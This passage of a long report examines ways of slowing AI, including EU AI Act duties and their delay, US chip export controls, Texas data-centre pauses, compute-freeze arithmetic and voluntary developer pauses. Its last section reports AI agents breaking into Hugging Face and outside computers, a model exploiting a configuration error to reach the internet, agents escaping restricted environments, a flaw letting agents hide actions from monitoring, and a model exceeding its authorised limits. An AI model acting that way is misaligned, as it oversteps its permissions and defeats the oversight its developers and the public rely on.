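If the company had reason to think the program endangered people's health, safety or rights, it would have to stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities. Public bodies must also register their use of high-risk systems and may not use one that is missing from the EU's database. Police who search recorded images for a suspect with facial recognition generally need approval from a judge or another independent authority within 48 hours. A deployer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

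These duties would slow adoption mainly by adding work before and after a purchase. They would not directly slow research, because the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as most testing before a product reaches the market.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the AI Act's duties for most high-risk uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review warns companies against treating this as a general pause, since other parts of the Act still apply. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* notes that organisations have had to label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest since 2 August 2026.

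The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to compliance having become more burdensome than expected. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. The law firm Cobalt also notes that the Commission had not finished its guidelines. A company without a standard to follow must work out for itself what counts as adequate testing or oversight, and a cautious one may decide not to use AI at all. A later deadline could therefore improve compliance as well as speed up adoption.

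European companies also feared losing ground to rivals that could use the same American systems with fewer conditions. This is a version of the argument that nobody can slow down without falling behind, applied to AI developers' customers. In July 2025 more than 40 large European firms asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. Two months later Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's weak growth, called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer.

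Opponents replied that people would go without protection for longer while employers, banks and police forces kept adopting the systems. More than 120 civil society groups called the Commission's wider package of changes to digital law the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The delay also rewarded companies that had put off preparing. Its effect may be lasting, because each extra month lets more systems onto the market before the rules apply, and the Act generally covers those systems only if their developers later change the design significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

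The strength of this objection depends on whether the standards are finished. The Commission originally proposed starting the rules once the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. The final law dropped the link to the standards and fixed those dates, so companies know when to be ready, but the rules will not start sooner if the standards are finished early. Governments that moved a deadline once because the standards were late will find it hard to refuse another delay if the standards are late again in 2027.

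The same amending law permanently reduced some duties. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The law also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI in a machine does not count as high-risk merely because it makes the machine more convenient or efficient.

The restraint on modified crops lasted much longer, largely because few Europeans were worse off for it. Shoppers saw little benefit in insect-resistant maize, most farmers managed without it, and imported feed kept meat cheap. AI already had millions of European users when the high-risk duties were due to take effect. Their employers could see what they would lose if adoption were delayed, but most of the people the rules would protect did not know which systems were being used to assess them.

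### AI use by European and American firms

The available figures show no clear gap between European and American firms' use of AI, though we would expect one if European law had seriously slowed adoption. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, while the US Census Bureau's survey found about 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. A difference of a few points in either direction means very little, because the EU counts only firms with at least ten employees, the American survey includes smaller ones, and the two surveys use different questions.

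Differences within the EU are much larger. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives these shares for 2025:

| Country | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% |
| Finland | 37.8% |
| Sweden | 35% |
| Bulgaria | 8.5% |
| Poland | 8.4% |
| Romania | 5.2% |

All six countries have the same AI Act and main privacy law, so EU law cannot explain why a Danish firm is eight times as likely to use AI as a Romanian one. Income, skills, the size of firms and the kind of work they do probably matter more. TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 16.4% of Italian firms used AI, about double the share a year earlier. Whatever harm the ChatGPT ban did in April 2023, it did not stop Italian firms from adopting AI quickly two years later.

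The timing also makes the AI Act an unlikely cause of any shortfall so far, since its high-risk duties have never applied, though firms may have held back in anticipation. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that the main obstacles to using AI in the EU's 2025 survey were a lack of expertise, worries about data privacy and legal uncertainty. Two of these three involve the law, so it has some influence. But a survey cannot show how many of the firms that blame legal uncertainty would have bought AI systems under clearer rules.

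European rules have more visibly delayed particular products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 but to the EU only in July, after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to its plan to train on Europeans' posts, and launched it there in March 2025. Delays of four to nine months are long in a field where the length of task that AI can complete may double in four months. However, other chatbots were available in the meantime, so European customers could usually use similar technology while they waited.

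### Bans on particular uses

Lawmakers have an easier task when they forbid only one use of a technology. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Since January 2025 California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone decide that a treatment is medically unnecessary, and a doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for paperwork.

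The EU's amending law added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or depicts child sexual abuse. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the ban starts on 2 December 2026. It covers tools designed for this purpose, and also general image generators if such images are foreseeable and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. But the EU states explicitly that the ban should not prevent developers from building the technical ability to generate images, so a company can keep improving its image model as long as it adds effective safeguards before release.

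Such bans attract less resistance because companies lose only a small part of their market. They may also encourage firms to develop safeguards, much as the ozone treaty led chemical companies to develop substitutes. Enforcement is harder when a rule requires a human decision, as California's does, because the human may simply approve whatever the software suggests, which would defeat the rule's purpose. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

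Limits on AI use also tend not to cover the use that most affects the pace of research, which takes place inside AI companies. Anthropic's engineers use Claude to help build its successors, and no rule about hiring, insurance or therapy applies to that work.

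## Limits on chips and data centres

Research inside AI companies needs chips, so a government can slow it directly by limiting compute. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. In 2026 Texas delayed new data centres, mainly because of their demands on its power grid and water.

### Why compute is easier to control than ideas

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to regulate than the other inputs to AI. Researchers can pass on a training method in conversation, and anyone with a dataset can copy it, but chips are physical objects that officials can count and stop at a border. Proposed AI laws and treaties often set their limits in units of compute for the same reason.

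Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the ones used to train leading models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory the chips need.

Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that six finished buildings at a campus in Abilene, Texas, can draw 618 megawatts, about as much as half a million American homes use on average.

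A government may still need the owners' help to learn what a site will use. In 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, sent data centre developers a survey of more than 250 questions. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that about 95% of projects answered, but that by 3 December only six of more than 400 had agreed to make their answers public. Developers had good reason to answer, because ERCOT could refuse to connect them.

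### American export rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell chips to China if they exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. It also restricted the sale of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with chips for China that had slower connections but nearly the same processing power for AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips.

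BIS closed that gap a year later by dropping the connection test. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the processing power of the H100, then the company's leading chip. But it had faster memory, so it was better suited to answering users than to training new models.

| Date | Change | Nvidia's main AI chip for China afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on processing power and connection speed | A800, then H800 |
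| October 2023 | Limits on processing power alone | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | None |
| August 2025 | H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200 |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping its licensed chips | None |

The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, so the January 2026 decision was a large concession. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country.

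Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the three months to late October. On 17 November its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped, without explaining why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lost his job the week before. He had had an affair with a woman the US government was investigating for possible links to chip smuggling and Chinese espionage. He was back in the post within two weeks.

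By early December Congress was close to making the limits harder to reverse. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) describes three bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The first would block sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The second would tighten limits on chipmaking tools, and the third would require exported chips to have a way to track their location or check stocks.

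President Trump sees the Blackwell ban as temporary. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he suggested China might buy the chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The controls would then delay China's access by a chip generation or two, and its compute could keep growing behind America's.

### Rented, smuggled and refused chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could apparently rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. As the controls tightened, much of the demand moved to other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes these imports largely to data centres that sold computing time to customers in China.

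A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of processing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, well under half the number DeepSeek used for V3. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit covers a single data centre or several that share work. Companies already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

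The rule seems to let a Chinese company rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites. The company could use these to answer customers' requests, but they would be of little use for a single large training run. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. BIS will depend on data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

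Smuggling is harder to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This wide range makes it difficult to say how much compute the controls have kept from China.

The Chinese government has also kept chips out. It restricted imports of the H200 to make companies use Chinese processors, and in November about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That is more than four times the median estimate of smuggled chips for 2024. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) dates the first deliveries to August. A Georgetown University researcher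 cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) said China had largely refused the H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

Beijing kept its own AI developers short of chips that an American company was willing to sell them, because it cared more about independence from American suppliers. It did not intend to slow AI research, but it accepted that risk. This counts against the argument that no country in a race can risk holding back.

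### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less compute for training. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said his company used most of its compute to serve customers, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in May 2025 that his company had stockpiled enough chips to train several more generations of models.

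Despite the shortage, the measured gap between Chinese and American models is short. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In May 2026 it estimated that open models, which anyone can download and which mostly come from China, were about four months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a half to a third as long as the leading models can.

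None of these estimates shows how large the gap would be without the controls. Chinese companies also had less money than their American rivals, and copying may have helped them keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting millions of Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts to train their own models. Comparisons of released models also miss any lead American companies have in unreleased ones.

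A constant lag also means that both countries are advancing at the same pace. If the controls had greatly slowed the growth of China's effective compute, Chinese models should have fallen further behind each year, and there is no clear sign of that yet. The controls may have set China back by some months without slowing its progress. Their effect could still grow, because developers trained many of the models in these comparisons on chips they had bought legally or stockpiled.

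The size of the gap also matters for the pace of American research. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the United States could not slow down alone, because China would "just jump ahead". He hoped export controls would create a margin, and suggested that with a two-year lead, American companies could spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. He added that the plan might be futile. A six-month pause would use up most or all of a lead of four to seven months.

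Controls might also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures when BIS published the November rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). But the rule evidently did not stop the two governments from talking. Xi Jinping welcomed Trump to Shenzhen two days later, and China's account of their meeting did not mention chips.

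### Whether the controls helped Chinese chipmakers

Huang has long argued that the controls hurt the United States by leaving the Chinese market to local chipmakers. He said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. In April 2026 he called giving up that market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia stood to gain billions of dollars from selling chips to China, but that does not make his argument wrong.

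The effect of export controls on Chinese chip designers fits the theory of directed technical change, which also explains the research on CFC substitutes. Alibaba and Tencent would probably have kept buying Nvidia's chips if they could, because those chips were better and engineers already knew how to program them. The controls gave Huawei and other Chinese designers a large market without their strongest competitor, and a good reason to improve their products.

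Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its industrial policy the next year, long before the American rules. Its refusal to allow imports of the H200 also suggests that renewed American sales would not have changed its plans.

How much Chinese companies can produce probably matters more than when they started. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Even if it succeeded, these chips would have less total processing power than the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official who favours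 the controls, calculated in December 2025 that the chips Huawei made that year had about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. He expected the share to fall to 2% by 2027 because Nvidia's chips were improving faster.

Both sides may therefore be right, since the controls seem to have limited China's compute in the short term while strengthening Chinese chip companies that could later make the controls ineffective. How soon they could do so depends heavily on access to chipmaking tools, because a ban on finished chips raises demand for Chinese ones, while a ban on tools restricts their supply. The tool restrictions are still loose enough that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

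Limits on exports to one country do not necessarily reduce the world's supply of compute. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If she is right, the rule will hold back Chinese developers and give their rivals more compute, so frontier research could speed up.

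### Texas's two pauses

Limits on data centres could in principle restrain everyone, including American companies. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to join the Texas grid. ERCOT, the grid operator, immediately halted its first group review of large power users and stopped approving data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start receiving power. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to halt their permits. According to News Anyway's *Texas Data Center Backlash Is Deserved, Governor Abbott Says* (2026), the permit pause covered even projects that would generate their own power.

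The permit pause lasted eight weeks. The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had finished its audit, and one of the first permits went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. The grid pause seems to have lasted longer. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in that month's election, has promised her own moratorium when she takes office in January 2027.

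Much less computing capacity is at stake than the requests for grid connections in Texas suggest. In August those requests totalled 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. The head of the state's utility commission said that much of this load would never come. Developers often ask for power at several sites and build at one. In September the grid operator, ERCOT, put projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top category and excluded more than 300 gigawatts from the review. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

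Abbott's office cited only one project that the pauses had ended, an unidentified data centre whose owner gave up before construction because it could not meet Abbott's standards. Projects already under way continued. Kern notes that the data centres still being built in Texas tend to have a customer and their own power supply, such as an off-grid power plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft. Large AI companies can best afford such arrangements, so a grid pause may delay their smaller competitors more than it delays frontier development.

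### Local bans and where the building goes

Opposition to data centres is widespread. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area. Many towns and counties have adopted temporary bans. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium, and in March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one.

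A local ban mostly changes where companies build. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 to save land and electricity, and began allowing a limited number in 2022. Meanwhile, companies turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which went from having hardly any data centres to being one of Asia's fastest-growing locations for them. AI training can move more easily than most computing because a developer doesn't need to be near its customers to train a model.

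Moving a project still takes time, because a new site needs land, permits and power, and other regions have queues too. Many bans at once could therefore reduce total capacity for a few years, even if each ban alone would only move construction elsewhere. Yet News Anyway reports that national spending on data centre construction had not slowed by 2026. A national moratorium would stop companies from moving projects to other US states, but they could still build abroad, for example in Canada or the Gulf states, if export rules let them take the chips there.

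### What a freeze on compute would do

Cotra measures effective compute by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of algorithms. This measure can be used to estimate what would happen if one or more governments stopped the growth of training compute. If compute grows 5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 3-fold a year.

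Progress that used to take a year would then take about two and a half years, not five. Researchers usually find that multiplying effective compute by the same factor brings a similar gain in capability each time, so the slowdown is the ratio of the logarithms. The logarithm of 15 is about 2.5 times the logarithm of 3.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth of effective compute | Growth with compute frozen | Slowdown |
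|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 9-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.7 times |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 3-fold | 2.5 times |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 6-fold | 1.9 times |

The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. AI systems that speed up research could increase these gains. Cotra's assumption that compute accounts for a third to a half of normal growth implies a smaller slowdown, of 1.5 to 2 times.

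The example also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate whether or not compute grows, which is doubtful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage increases with scale, so these methods would bring smaller gains if training runs stopped growing. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and in Cotra's formula, cutting it to a quarter would halve the speed of algorithmic progress. A 3-fold yearly gain from algorithms would become 1.7-fold, and combining that cut with a freeze on training compute would slow overall progress to about a fifth of its speed.

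The effect of a limit depends on what it covers. A cap on only the size of training runs could speed up algorithmic research, because companies would have spare chips for experiments. A cap on all AI chips would restrict both training runs and research, but it would also restrict hospitals and businesses that use existing models.

### The overhang objection

Critics of a freeze on training larger models argue that it would only delay progress and then cause a sudden jump. If chipmakers keep producing chips during the freeze, unused computing power accumulates, which researchers call an overhang. Developers could then use all of it at once when the freeze ends. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, favoured building powerful AI sooner, partly because there would be less spare computing power and capabilities would therefore rise more gradually.

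The size of the jump depends on what the freeze covers. Without a freeze, effective compute in the example grows 225-fold in two years. If the size of training runs is frozen for those two years, better algorithms still bring a 9-fold gain, while the stock of chips grows 25-fold. When the freeze ends, developers could in principle immediately start runs 25 times as large and soon catch up with the old trend. They would skip the intermediate models in which people might have noticed problems.

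If the freeze instead stopped the chip stock from growing, developers would have no spare hardware to bring into use when it ended. They would start again from the 9-fold gain and, if growth returned to its old rate, take about another 14 months to reach the 225-fold level, so the delay would be lasting.

Supporters of a freeze also reply that companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train larger models. Customer demand would still sustain some of the growth. Supporters add that governments could raise a cap in steps instead of removing it all at once. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, looked in 2023 for other technologies that had jumped back to their old trend after a pause and found no clear example. However, few of the technologies he examined resemble AI, because the same AI chips can serve customers during a freeze and train a larger model afterwards.

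An agreement might also end in a disorderly way. If one government left early, the others would have a strong reason to start using their spare chips at once. The H200s in Hong Kong are a small example of such a reserve, since Chinese developers could begin using 600,000 of them within months if Beijing changed its mind and Washington did not intervene.

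## Pauses by AI developers, 2023 to 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their own training, although no law required it and their competitors kept working. Many people in the AI industry doubt that a company would hold back by choice while its rivals carried on, and in 2023 no leading developer stopped when tens of thousands of people asked them all to.

### The open letter of March 2023

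On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time developing shared safety rules. The institute wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every important developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

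More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Few signatories could have stopped a frontier training run, whereas the biologists who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA could halt their own experiments.

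Even a willing company would have had trouble following the letter. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so a competitor could not tell which of its training runs would exceed the limit. The companies also had no way to check on each other. In April 2023, Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed a six-month pause because he thought it would benefit China.

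No leading developer announced a pause in the six months after the March 2023 open letter called for one, and no government imposed one. Google announced in May that it was training its next flagship model, Gemini. But nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during those six months, so someone who followed only product launches might have thought the industry had complied.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He thinks studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Supporters of the 2023 letter calling for a pause could reply that governments also needed time to prepare, whatever the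 models could do. Still, a company is more likely to stop if it has a list of problems to fix, and by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had such a list.

### Promises to pause and their exceptions

After the letter, developers began promising to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

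Competition soon weakened these promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

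The new condition is understandable, since a company that stops in a close race may fall behind. But Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have a lead large enough to oblige it to stop. The exception for close races also means that a rival that would slow down if it were sure the others would too can't rely on Anthropic's promise.

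In June 2026 Anthropic also said it would slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches, a blog very critical of the company, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The blog was right about the pledge, but Anthropic later delayed some of its work without waiting for its rivals.

### Held-back models and halted training, February to August 2026

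Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release between February and June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay slowed adoption more directly than research.

Fortune (2026) reports that in June Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. A government could evidently get a leading product withdrawn almost overnight, but only temporarily, since Anthropic released an updated Fable on 1 September. As with ChatGPT in Italy, the order restricted who could use the product and did not stop Anthropic from training new models.

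The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted the US government to help develop tools for a slowdown, but did not ask their employers to pause. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, thought the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

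Within weeks, Gao's employer, OpenAI, had unilaterally stopped some of its work. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, developers reward a model for good results on tasks. The pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

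OpenAI reassigned engineers as well as stopping machines. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a quarter of production engineering projects had temporarily stopped so that engineers could work on securing the company's systems. The halts did not keep its next model, GPT-6 Astra, off the market for long, and OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September.

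In a similar case, Anthropic's models broke into outside computers during security tests because a testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. The company suspended some of these tests. For several weeks, it also paused the reinforcement learning environments (sets of practice tasks and the software in which a model attempts them) that it considered riskiest, though training could continue in others. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

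Outsiders had to take both companies' word for what they stopped and when they started again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Predictability matters because a rival that learns of a pause after it has ended cannot respond by slowing down too.

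### Amodei's September essay and the replies

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September. He wrote that he had changed his mind for two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He worried that a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

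The essay did not announce a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting training. He proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which allows evaluators to check a slowdown but does not cause one.

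Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model of its own. Meta's delay suggests that a company can reject a common slowdown and still hold back a product it thinks is unsafe.

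Altman's promise is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the rest. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. But using evaluators does little to reduce a company's lead, and no rival responded to the essay by promising to train more slowly.

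### OpenAI's eleven days in September

On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This pause was broader than the one in August and ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models that day.

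While training was paused, OpenAI still used its strongest models to test its security. As OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's restricted research environments. The agents found routes to the internet and ways to communicate between systems that should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training.

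Outsiders could see evidence of some of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, and that Brotli's maintainers then released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. This confirms that OpenAI did security research, but not that it had stopped training. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened.

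The day before, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reported vulnerabilities they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Even with inside access, they could not yet confirm that the September pause had been long enough.

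On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. By late October the commentator Mowshowitz was nonetheless already waiting for its successor, version 6.2, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

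### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

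Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects during the delay. It had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make it harder for hackers to steal the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

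Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But it had released updates to Fable and Mythos on 9 November, and its existing products stayed on sale. The pause delayed the next generation of models, but nothing in the announcement stopped Anthropic from using reinforcement learning to improve models it had already pretrained.

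Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on safety, security and alignment (getting a system to behave as people intend) is exempt. Anthropic's engineers can keep using the previous model, so the wait slows their work only to the extent that the new model would have been more useful.

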